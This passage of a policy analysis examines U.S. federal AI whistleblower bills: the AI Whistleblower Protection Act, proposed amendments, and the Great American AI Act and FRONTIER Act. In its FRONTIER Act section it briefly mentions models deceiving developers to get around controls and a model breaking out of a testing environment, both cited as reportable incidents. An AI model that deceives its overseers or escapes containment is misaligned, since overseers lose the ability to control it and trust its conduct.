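Employers can ask the department's judges to suspend the order, and a developer would probably argue that it could not safely give an estranged employee access to its models again. Courts have also hesitated to enforce such orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, a divided appeals court in New York declined to enforce one. The AI bill sets out its own relief for a worker who is "prevailing", so an employer could argue that nobody has prevailed at the preliminary stage.

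### Going to court

If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal district court, where either side can have a jury trial. The aviation statute has no such provision, so Barnett could not take his retaliation complaint to a jury while the department worked on it. If the department issues its decision in time, the losing side can only ask a federal appeals court to review it.

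The bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, which Legal 500 contrasts with the three years available to federal employees. But a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint. The 90-day deadline in the aviation statute, half of what Sarbanes-Oxley allows, would therefore apply. The Labor Department applies a 90-day limit to complaints under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which borrows the same procedure in similar words.

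The table below shows how the process would work for a hypothetical engineer, assuming the bill has become law. Her employer fires her on 3 March 2027 for telling a Senate committee about an ignored test result.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | The developer fires the engineer | The 90 days begin |
| 8 April 2027 | She files a complaint with the Labor Department | She is in time by almost eight weeks |
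| 1 June 2027 | Her last day to file, if she had waited | 90 days after the firing |
| 7 June 2027 | The department finds in her favour and orders reinstatement | 60 days after the complaint |
| 7 July 2027 | Last day for the developer to object and request a hearing | 30 days after the findings |
| 6 October 2027 | With no final decision, she may sue | More than 180 days after the complaint |
| 3 March 2030 | Her time to sue may run out | Three years after she knew the facts |
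| 3 March 2033 | Her time to sue may run out, on another reading | Six years after the firing |

An engineer who first consulted a lawyer in July 2027 would normally be too late to file, so the later dates in the table would not apply to her. The department excuses late complaints only in narrow circumstances, such as when a worker has mistakenly sent the same complaint to the wrong agency. Ninety days is short for someone who has just lost a job and may be negotiating a severance agreement. The deadline is even harder to meet when the retaliation is hard to notice, as with a withheld promotion.

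The last two dates in the table differ because the drafting is unclear. The bill bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. On a literal reading, the claim ends when the first of these limits expires, which for most dismissals would be the three-year limit. But the bill also bars all lawsuits after ten years, which would have no effect if claims always expired within six. A court might let the later of the two dates govern, up to the ten-year maximum.

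A worker who wins would get reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, and legal costs, including reasonable lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. The department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity, which can make up much of an AI researcher's income.

### What the bill does not demand

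Several things that appear in other whistleblower laws, or in the requests made to companies since 2024, are missing from the U.S. Senate text:

- **An internal channel.** The bill protects people who tell a supervisor. It does not oblige the company to set up a hotline, accept anonymous reports, investigate them or reply.
- **Notices to staff.** The company would not have to tell its workers that the law exists.
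- **Fines.** An employer that loses pays the worker and nothing to the government. A large developer could easily afford double back pay for one engineer, though publicity and the discovery of internal documents might cost it more.
- **Rewards.** A successful whistleblower would receive no share of any penalty. Legal 500 points out that the False Claims Act, a separate statute that pays people who expose fraud against the government, might still apply to some AI cases.
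- **A size threshold.** The bill has no minimum for revenue, staff or computing power. This omission makes it broader than laws written for frontier developers, since it would bind a start-up with three employees.

Complying would therefore cost a developer little up front. It would need to review its employment, contractor and exit agreements, and warn managers against punishing people for protected reports. It would also have good reason to keep better records of why it disciplines people, because vague recollections are unlikely to amount to clear and convincing evidence. The new costs would fall mostly on companies that retaliate or appear to have done so.

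### Trade secrets and security

AI companies argue that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets. That concern has some merit for this bill, which lacks the trade-secret exception in California's section 1102.5. A worker explaining why a model is dangerous may have to describe how the company trained it, and a leaked report about weak security could show a thief how to exploit it.

Supporters of the bill can answer that it protects disclosures only to officials, Congress and people inside the company, so an employee who posted the same information online would have no protection. Much of the bill also serves the companies' interest in secrecy, because a worker who reports that outsiders could steal the newest model helps protect the employer's most valuable secret.

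Trade secrets are well protected when employees disclose them to federal agencies, since federal law makes it a crime for agency staff to reveal them without authority. The safeguards are weaker in Congress. The Constitution protects members from legal consequences for what they say in legislative proceedings, which is how Senator Mike Gravel could read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record in 1971. The bill sets no confidentiality rules for congressional offices that receive reports. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it also does not require that an agency receiving a report be federal, so state regulators seem to qualify, and the text does not expressly exclude foreign ones. Congress could address these gaps without removing the whistleblower protection by naming the recipients more precisely or requiring secure channels for technical details.

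Trade secret law may also put employees at risk. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it does not address whether a worker may copy internal documents to support the report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The bill's definition of "AI violation" includes dangers that break no law, and the 2016 Act may not cover reports of those dangers. An employer could argue that such a report misused a trade secret and was therefore unlawful and unprotected by the bill. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but a cautious lawyer would still advise a client to describe the danger and leave out the technical method wherever possible.

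### Support and status in Congress

The bill's sponsors present it mainly as a response to restrictive contracts. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage current and former AI employees from making disclosures to the federal government. Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons, in a statement from his office (2025), gave more weight to learning when AI poses a substantial danger to the public. The other original co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz.

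Outside Congress, the bill has the support of the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, which both campaign for whistleblowers, and the Center for AI Policy. Senator Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which has jurisdiction over it. Gitau and colleagues think the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong AI whistleblower legislation, though they propose amendments in five areas.

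This support had not led to a committee vote by mid-2026. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to Cassidy's committee on 15 May 2025. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, still listed that referral as the latest action. The House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

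In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a roll-call vote, but a single objection stops it. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 does not name an objector or explain why the bill failed to pass. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but those appear to have been other bills.

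A bill can still pass after a senator blocks a request for unanimous consent, as Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* notes of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked this way before the recess. Grassley could ask again after the Senate returned on 9 November, or supporters could try to add the text to a larger bill. Lawmakers were already trying to add chip-export rules to the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

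The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lapses, a member would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would go back to committee. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so they will decide which bills get a hearing in the new Congress. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change of control need not hurt its chances, but its supporters will have to persuade the new Democratic chair of Cassidy's committee.

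## How do experts want the federal bill strengthened?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not passed, so its sponsors can still change the text. In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, jointly published draft amendments. The analysis by Gitau and colleagues mainly covers these amendments. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, by two of Gitau's co-authors (Ganz and Koch, 2026), sets out the general standards behind the amendments. Ganz and Koch want Congress to pass the bill, ideally strengthened with fines, criminal penalties and a ban on contracts that discourage reports.

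In the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* (2025), Bullock and Arnold agree with the amendments about what workers should be able to report, but they want fewer penalties and give more weight to keeping reports confidential.

### Which reports would count

The first proposed amendment would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the definition of an AI violation. A worker could then report a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the company had responded to it. Gitau and colleagues argue that the current wording makes a whistleblower show both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. It also lets a company put a flimsy filter on a dangerous model, fire the employee who reported the danger, and claim that the employee had no protection because the company had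 responded.

The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists and that the company failed to respond adequately, which lightens the double burden. Deleting the condition about the company's response would help most when someone reports a danger on the day they discover it, before the company has had time to respond. The precedent is the law for federal employees, whose "substantial and specific danger" standard has no such condition and has been applied by courts for three decades.

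Bullock and Arnold recommended the same phrase, partly because it excludes vague fears. In Lawfare's podcast interview *A Right to Warn*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein brought up a Google employee who had claimed that a chatbot was sentient, and Bullock replied that the phrase is designed to exclude such claims. The amendment would keep that restriction, so it would do little for a researcher worried about systems that do not yet exist.

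A second amendment would extend the bill to cover reports of state AI law violations. As written, the bill would protect a researcher who reports a breach of California's AI safety rules only if the report also describes a federal violation or a qualifying danger. The amendment would matter most to people who work outside the state whose law their employer has broken, such as an engineer in Texas who writes to California's attorney general. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal employees' law protects reports about "any law, rule, or regulation", but they accept that basing a federal statute on state violations would raise legal complications. The amendment would also raise political complications, because Obernolte, who introduced the House bill, may not want a federal statute that helps to enforce state AI laws. According to Bullock and Arnold, he was the driving force behind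 a 2025 attempt to displace those laws.

The bill already protects people who assist an official investigation. A third amendment would add people who help a colleague make a report, and people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. Federal employees have both protections. Under the amendment, a manager could not discipline an engineer for refusing to falsify test results that a statute requires the company to file. But if releasing a dangerous model was lawful, an engineer would be protected for reporting the danger and not for refusing to release the model.

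### Testers whom the developer does not pay

Outside organisations often test a model before its release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership with the developer. Their researchers may learn that a company has published only its favourable results, or designed a test to make the model look less capable than it is. The bill defines an employer by payment, so it probably gives these researchers no claim against the developer.

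Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence the protected party's work. A developer could still end a partnership for poor work, but it could not cut off a tester's access for writing to Congress. Testers could go directly to federal court, because the Labor Department's procedure assumes an employment dispute.

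Congress has widened whistleblower laws in this way before. In 2010 it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to employees of public companies' subsidiaries, after Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that narrow readings of the law had led the Labor Department to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a public company's contractors. A 2013 law protects people who work for federal contractors and grant recipients.

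The Institute for Law & AI also wants outside testers covered, including volunteers. The draft may cover more people than intended, because a business customer with early access to a model usually has a written agreement too. But it would miss independent researchers who test a public product without an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues note that companies can suspend these researchers' accounts or sue them.

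### Proving retaliation

Under the bill, a worker must show that their report contributed to the employer's decision to punish them. Gitau and colleagues would have the law presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California's SB 497 does. This presumption would have helped Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections to "adult mode", if her objections had qualified as a protected report.

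The presumption would help workers less in Labor Department proceedings, where suspicious timing already helps to show that a report was a contributing factor. It could help more in court, where workers may face a harder test under the bill. But the draft does not specify how much evidence an employer needs to rebut the presumption, and an employer could avoid it by waiting until day 91 to retaliate.

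Developers would need to document performance problems before a report arrives, and have a lawyer review any discipline in the 90 days after it. Ganz and Koch also want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning warnings given as part of normal work, because otherwise an employer could argue that a tester who reported a danger was only doing their job. Combined with the presumption, this would make discipline particularly difficult with safety staff. A tester who writes up dangerous results every week would always be within 90 days of a protected report, so the company would have to justify any demotion or dismissal.

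None of the amendments changes the 90-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. Gitau and colleagues list the bill's six-year limit on lawsuits among its strengths, but a worker who misses the 90-day deadline normally cannot sue. Ganz and Koch recommend giving workers at least three years to file retaliation claims. Putting that deadline in the bill would probably help more workers than the presumption would.

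### Returning to work during the case

Gitau and colleagues say the bill offers relief only after a worker has won. They want it to adopt a power from California's Labor Code that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary order after finding reasonable cause to believe that an employer broke the law.

This overlooks the aviation procedure, which already lets a worker get a preliminary reinstatement order that stays in effect even if the employer objects. The procedure's weakness is in enforcement, because the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets the department or the worker ask a federal district court to enforce an order "issued under paragraph (3)", which deals with final orders, but preliminary orders come under paragraph (2).

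In October 2022, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration ordered Exxon Mobil to immediately rehire two scientists, Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, who alleged that the company had fired them for leaking concerns to the media. When they asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order, the judge held that the court had no power to do so. According to Epstein Becker Green's *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, the judge reasoned that nobody has "found" a violation until the Department of Labor issues its final order. The Department of Labor (2023) argued on appeal that this reading defeats Congress's instruction that reinstatement should not wait.

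The appeals court never settled the question. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Refuses to Enforce Preliminary Reinstatement Order Issued by OSHA* explains that the scientists had by then dropped the administrative case to sue Exxon separately. The Third Circuit (2024) held that this had ended the order, vacated the judge's ruling and told the lower court to dismiss the case as moot. Under the AI bill, a worker who uses the right to sue after 180 days might likewise lose a reinstatement order they already have.

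An amendment is therefore worthwhile, though a simpler one might be enough. Whistleblower Network News' *Close Loopholes Airline Safety Whistleblower Law* calls for Congress to add preliminary reinstatement to the aviation law's enforcement clauses, and the AI bill could include a similar sentence. The Californian power would apply at the same stage as a preliminary order, so it would not return anyone to work sooner. Ganz and Koch would go further and let workers petition for relief themselves. The Mine Act, which Gitau and colleagues cite as a federal precedent, is faster still, because a miner can win temporary reinstatement once the Labor Department finds that the complaint is not frivolous. In some mining cases, the employer pays the miner to stay at home until the case ends. That arrangement might suit an AI developer that does not want a dismissed engineer to have access to its models.

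### What retaliation would cost

One proposed amendment would expressly include equity in the back pay awarded to whistleblowers. The bill would give workers who win their cases double back pay, but it does not specify whether that includes equity. Engineers at Anthropic have a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. Courts have sometimes awarded lost stock options as damages, but they often treat the value as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that options are not "wages".

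Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue fires an engineer who makes $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, for making a protected report. She earns nothing for 18 months and then wins her case. The table excludes interest, legal costs, other damages and any change in the value of the shares.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay she lost | $278,500 × 1.5 | $417,750 |
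| Total pay she lost, with equity | $557,000 × 1.5 | $835,500 |
| Double back pay, cash only | $417,750 × 2 | $835,500 |
| Double back pay, with equity | $835,500 × 2 | $1,671,000 |
| Maximum fine under the amendments | 1% of $20 billion | $200,000,000 |

If back pay covers only cash, doubling it only replaces what she lost. If it also includes equity, the award penalizes the company, though the penalty is still small for a company of this size. Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy covering 20 to 30% of the actual harm is inadequate. Those percentages do not apply to this example, because the cash-only award equals all her lost pay. They would apply to an engineer who lost between about $2.8 million and $4.2 million in total, which could happen if she also forfeited a grant of shares that had risen sharply.

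Back pay may not cover shares that an employee has already earned. Sayidali and colleagues therefore suggest adding a sentence to the bill that expressly defines clawing back equity as retaliation. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake when he left OpenAI, more than the engineer's largest award in the table.

The maximum proposed fine is $200 million, about 120 times the engineer's award with equity. It would apply to each violation, so a company that suspended her and later dismissed her might face twice as much. The Secretary of Labor could impose a smaller fine, but the draft contains no criteria for choosing the amount. Individuals who retaliate would face a fine of up to $10,000.

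Gitau and colleagues defend a percentage because a fixed sum means little to the largest developers. They compare a $600,000 payout with a company's $6 billion annual spending on stock compensation. That is a good argument against a low fixed fine, but revenue is a poor measure of wrongdoing or danger. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and $5 million in sales could be training a very dangerous model, yet it would risk at most $50,000. The bill also covers employers outside the AI industry. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales and a 2% profit margin could lose half a year's profit for punishing one worker who reported that its hiring software broke federal discrimination law. Congress could keep the percentage as a ceiling and add criteria such as the seriousness of the danger, the harm to the worker and any earlier violations.

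The fine could also face a constitutional challenge because the draft lets the Secretary of Labor impose it after an administrative hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A developer could argue that it has the same right under the draft.

Ganz and Koch would ideally have such fines go to the harmed worker, as California's penalties do. That makes sense in California, where the maximum under section 1102.5 is $10,000. But with a fine of 1% of revenue, the engineer could receive $200 million because her employer was rich and treated her badly, whether or not her report was important.

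### Prison for managers

Under another amendment, a manager who knowingly and willfully punished a whistleblower, with intent to retaliate, could go to prison for up to one year. The maximum would rise to five years if the manager used or threatened force, or if the report concerned a substantial and specific danger. Most safety warnings that the bill protects concern such a danger, so the five-year maximum would apply to the typical AI case.

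Federal law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That law does not cover reports to Congress or warnings about dangers that break no law. Gitau and colleagues modelled their draft criminal penalty on laws in Oklahoma and California, and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions. A company can absorb a damages award, but a manager who risks prison might refuse to sign the dismissal letter. That risk could also make managers reluctant to discipline anyone who has made a report, even when they have good reason to, though a prosecutor would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

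### Employees on visas

Many people at frontier developers are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, most often the H-1B. If they lose their jobs, they may also have to leave the country and lose years of progress toward permanent residence. A dismissed H-1B worker usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The Labor Department also aims to issue its first finding within 60 days, so even a prompt investigation might end too late.

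The amendment would define retaliation to include withdrawing or declining to renew a visa petition in response to a protected report. A worker who made a credible showing to the Department of Homeland Security could get permission to stay and work for up to two years without first winning the retaliation case, and could renew that permission while the complaint was pending. Developers would have to take the same care with sponsorship decisions as with dismissals.

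Gitau and colleagues describe the POWER Act as a precedent, but it is also only a proposed bill. The change would also bring immigration, one of the most divisive subjects in Congress, into a labour bill whose main strength is bipartisan support. A narrower version could list visa sponsorship among the terms of employment that employers may not use to punish workers, and leave out the new duties for Homeland Security. This version would give workers a claim but no right to stay in the country while pursuing it.

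### Contracts that discourage reports

The bill would stop a developer from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but the developer could still ask staff to sign one. Gitau and colleagues would ban agreements that staff could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports. The idea comes from the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which an agreement can be unlawful even if it never silenced anyone. Developers would have to review the contracts of current and former staff and add a clear statement that nothing in them prevents a report to the authorities.

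The Institute for Law & AI considers such a ban but suggests that declaring the agreements unenforceable, as the bill does, would be less controversial. Sayidali and colleagues support a ban, citing a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. The report found that broad agreements deter staff who do not know that courts would refuse to enforce them.

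The SEC's experience suggests a ban needs an active enforcer. The agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty, yet Sayidali and colleagues say companies keep writing such agreements. The proposed amendment does not name anyone to enforce the ban. An employee who stays silent has lost no pay to recover, and the draft fine applies only to violations of the bill's subsection (a), which prohibits retaliation. If Congress put the ban in that subsection, the fine would apply, possibly to each contract separately. A developer with 1,000 faulty agreements could then, in theory, be fined up to ten times its annual revenue.

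Ganz and Koch recommend a cheaper, partial remedy, in which AI companies tell staff about their rights in either workplace notices or an annual letter that each employee acknowledges. Employees who know they may contact a regulator are less likely to obey a clause that seems to forbid it. The proposed amendments to the bill do not include this recommendation.

### Going to the press

The bill does not protect anyone who takes a concern to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in any of three situations:

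- The worker has already reported through internal or external channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- The worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- The worker reasonably believes that the official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The amendments recommend protecting public disclosure, except of classified information. They say this would be unprecedented in American law but point to other countries that have such protection. Ganz and Koch co-wrote the amendments, yet their guide, published the same month, advises against the protection in the United States because it would be "unprecedented". Neither publication explains why the recommendations differ.

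American law already protects some disclosures to the press. The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover federal employees who speak to reporters, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a journalist that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert. Teresa Chambers, the police chief whose case helped define "substantial and specific danger", had spoken to the Washington Post. In the private sector, a federal court in Kansas held in *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982) that workplace safety law protected an employee who had talked to a newspaper.

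Other courts have been stricter with company employees. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors who had leaked information to a newspaper, because the Act lists who may receive a report and the press is not on the list. The AI bill also lists its recipients, so a court would very probably read it the same way.

Bullock told Lawfare that he supports that limit because disclosures to the press could expose trade secrets to competitors. Rozenshtein doubted that reports to the government would achieve much, because the government has few AI rules to enforce and may choose not to act. Bullock replied that an employee can still tip off a newspaper anonymously. Anonymity is a weak safeguard when only six people have seen a test result, since the company will know whom to question.

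The third condition in the amendment is the riskiest. Many employees expect retaliation if they use official channels, and some would have good grounds to expect it, so they could go straight to the press. The exception for classified information would do little to limit this risk, because most of an AI developer's secrets are not classified. The draft would not expressly stop a worker from publishing the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad law could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability.

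The draft might also fail to protect the worker. Federal trade secret law gives no immunity for publication, so a company could argue that disclosing trade secrets to a newspaper was not a "lawful act" and that the bill therefore did not protect it. Congress could reduce both problems by protecting a public statement that a danger exists and that the company has ignored it, while excluding technical details that would help someone copy or misuse the model. This would cover much of what the public needs to know, but without the details, a worker would have trouble proving a claim that the company flatly denied.

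### The case for a lighter bill

Bullock and Arnold value the bill partly because it requires nothing of companies except that they not retaliate. They think this explains why people who usually oppose AI regulation have supported whistleblower bills.

The Institute for Law & AI also recommends that any federal law create a formal way to report AI risks, such as a government hotline or an office experienced in handling sensitive technical information. If companies still worried about trade secrets, Congress could protect reports of danger only when they go to this office. That limit would narrow the bill, which also protects reports to Congress and supervisors, whereas the amendments would let whistleblowers report to more recipients. Bullock told Lawfare that the sponsors seem to have avoided naming an office because doing so would commit the government to act and raise the disputed question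 of which agency should regulate AI.

Ganz and Koch want companies to do more of the work. Each developer would run an anonymous internal channel that is independent of its executives and lawyers, preferably under the board. The person who made a report would get monthly updates, and officers and directors would get reports and responses every quarter. The July amendments do not include this channel either, although it would probably change a developer's daily practice more than anything they do include.

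Stronger protection could also have side effects. Rozenshtein suggested that companies might hire fewer people, screen applicants for loyalty, or restrict information so that fewer employees know enough to report anything. Bullock agreed that these concerns were valid in theory but saw little sign that AI companies were worried enough about whistleblowers to behave that way. However, he was discussing the bill without the amendments. A company facing a $200 million fine, and managers facing prison, would have more reason to limit knowledge of problems to a small group.

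Each addition may make the bill harder to pass, particularly by unanimous consent. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By August, three of the four people who wrote the July analysis were asking for fewer changes. Sayidali and colleagues wanted a ban on silencing contracts, protection for unpaid outside testers, and a sentence on equity. They left out the revenue-based fine, the criminal penalties and the protection for going public.

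## What would broader federal AI safety bills add?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report breaches of federal law, but federal law contains few rules written for AI developers. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would create such rules and protect people who report breaches of them. When they introduced the safety rules as a bill in July, they left out the whistleblower protection.

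### The Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers frontier models in its first title and research funding, cybersecurity and layoffs elsewhere. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire licensed auditors to check it. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

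Section 113 of the draft protects whistleblowers, and most of it matches the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It covers current and former employees and contractors, who could report to the same officials, members of Congress and supervisors. Both bills also have the same Labor Department procedure, double back pay, ban on waivers, and confusing choice between three-year and six-year limits on lawsuits.

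Section 113 of the draft applies to any employer in commerce that pays someone for work, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes it as a rule for "AI companies". A nurse who reports a hospital's faulty triage software could therefore use it if the hospital was breaking federal law. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, accordingly told employers to focus less on the dispute over state laws and more on provisions such as this one. The draft also omits the U.S. Senate bill's exclusion for word processors and other common products.

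Section 113 covers a narrower range of worker reports. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. The definition has no separate category for security vulnerabilities and omits a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

Reports of dangers that break no law might still be protected, because section 113 also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One paragraph covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and the other covers refusing an order to break the law. A developer would argue that Congress wrote both paragraphs for government employees and job applicants. The worker could answer that the cross-reference would then have almost no effect, since section 113 regulates employers that are "persons", which in federal law does not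 normally include the government. But the worker's reading would also protect a factory worker who reported a dangerous boiler that had nothing to do with AI, and a court may doubt that Congress intended that in an AI bill. The sponsors could settle the question by adding the danger category to the definition.

Section 113 does not require an employer to tell staff about their rights or to run a reporting channel. The summary from Trahan's office lists neither duty among the transparency rules for frontier developers.

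The draft's auditing system creates another gap, because section 113 protects reports to agencies, Congress and people inside the company, but the licensed auditors are private organisations. Developers would have to give these auditors access to their personnel, so an auditor might first learn from an engineer that the company had ignored its safety plan. The engineer could argue that an auditor hired by the company is "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but it would be simpler for Congress to add auditors to the list of recipients.

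### What the FRONTIER Act left out

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the June draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. It was therefore split up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July.

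The FRONTIER Act did not keep section 113. The official summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), covers all nine sections of the bill, and none protects whistleblowers. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, lists audits, incident reporting and risk plans but not protection for staff.

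The sponsors did not explain the omission in their announcement. Committee jurisdiction may have played a part. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), while the Committee on Education and Workforce has jurisdiction over retaliation complaints at the Labor Department. That committee already has Obernolte's version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (BillTrack50, 2025). Most of section 113 was already before Congress in that older bill, so the sponsors did not need to move it into a new one.

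The FRONTIER Act would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set up a confidential way for developers and any "member of the public," which would include employees, to report critical safety incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore slightly overstated the problem when it complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations.

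The channel for reporting critical safety incidents would be of limited use to employees. The bill defines these incidents as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm caused by a catastrophic risk, a developer's loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition does not cover a company's decision to ignore its own safety plan. A second channel, for reports of catastrophic risks that have not yet caused harm, is open only to large developers. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. The bill also would not stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source of a report.

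One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that an incident in which a model had just broken out of its developer's testing environment should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a loss of control once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the developer did not report it, the government would probably depend on an insider to find out, and the FRONTIER Act would not protect that insider.

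### Would federal law displace state protections?

Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would preempt some state AI laws, meaning federal law would displace them. The sponsors argued in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". For employees, the important question is whether preemption would also remove the whistleblower protections in state frontier AI laws.

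Under the June draft, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. State laws of general application and common law remedies would survive. California's section 1102.5, which protects employees in every industry, would therefore remain in force, and most lawsuits based on the public policy exception could still proceed.

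The whistleblower part of California's SB 53 is harder to classify. It applies only to frontier developers, so it may not be a law of general application. But the draft defines development as what a developer does "with respect to an artificial intelligence model" before deployment, such as training it or deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Firing an engineer is an action toward an employee rather than a model, so a court could reasonably conclude that a ban on retaliation does not regulate model development.

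The sponsors seem to have expected a different result. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and lists whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. It also says the draft would preserve general labor and workplace protections. A developer sued under SB 53 would cite the plan to federalize that law, and the employee would respond by citing the promise to preserve workplace protections.

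If the developer won, employees would lose SB 53's anonymous internal channel, which section 113 lacks, and its express protection for some reports of catastrophic danger, which section 113 may or may not match. The outcome could also depend on whether the model had been released, because the draft preserves state rules about what happens after deployment. State law might then protect an engineer who warns about a released model but not one who warns about an unreleased model.

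The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. According to the July summary from Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. Protection against retaliation is not one of the three areas, so the employee-protection parts of those laws should not be preempted. A developer would have a weak argument that an internal channel for safety concerns is a form of incident reporting, because the bill uses that term for reports to the government.

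The FRONTIER Act could still affect state protections indirectly. Some state laws protect employees who report breaches of the state's own transparency rules, and preempting those rules would leave fewer breaches to report. California employees would lose little protection because Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal statutes, so they could report a breach of the equivalent federal duty instead. An employee in a state without a comparable law might have no protection for the same report.

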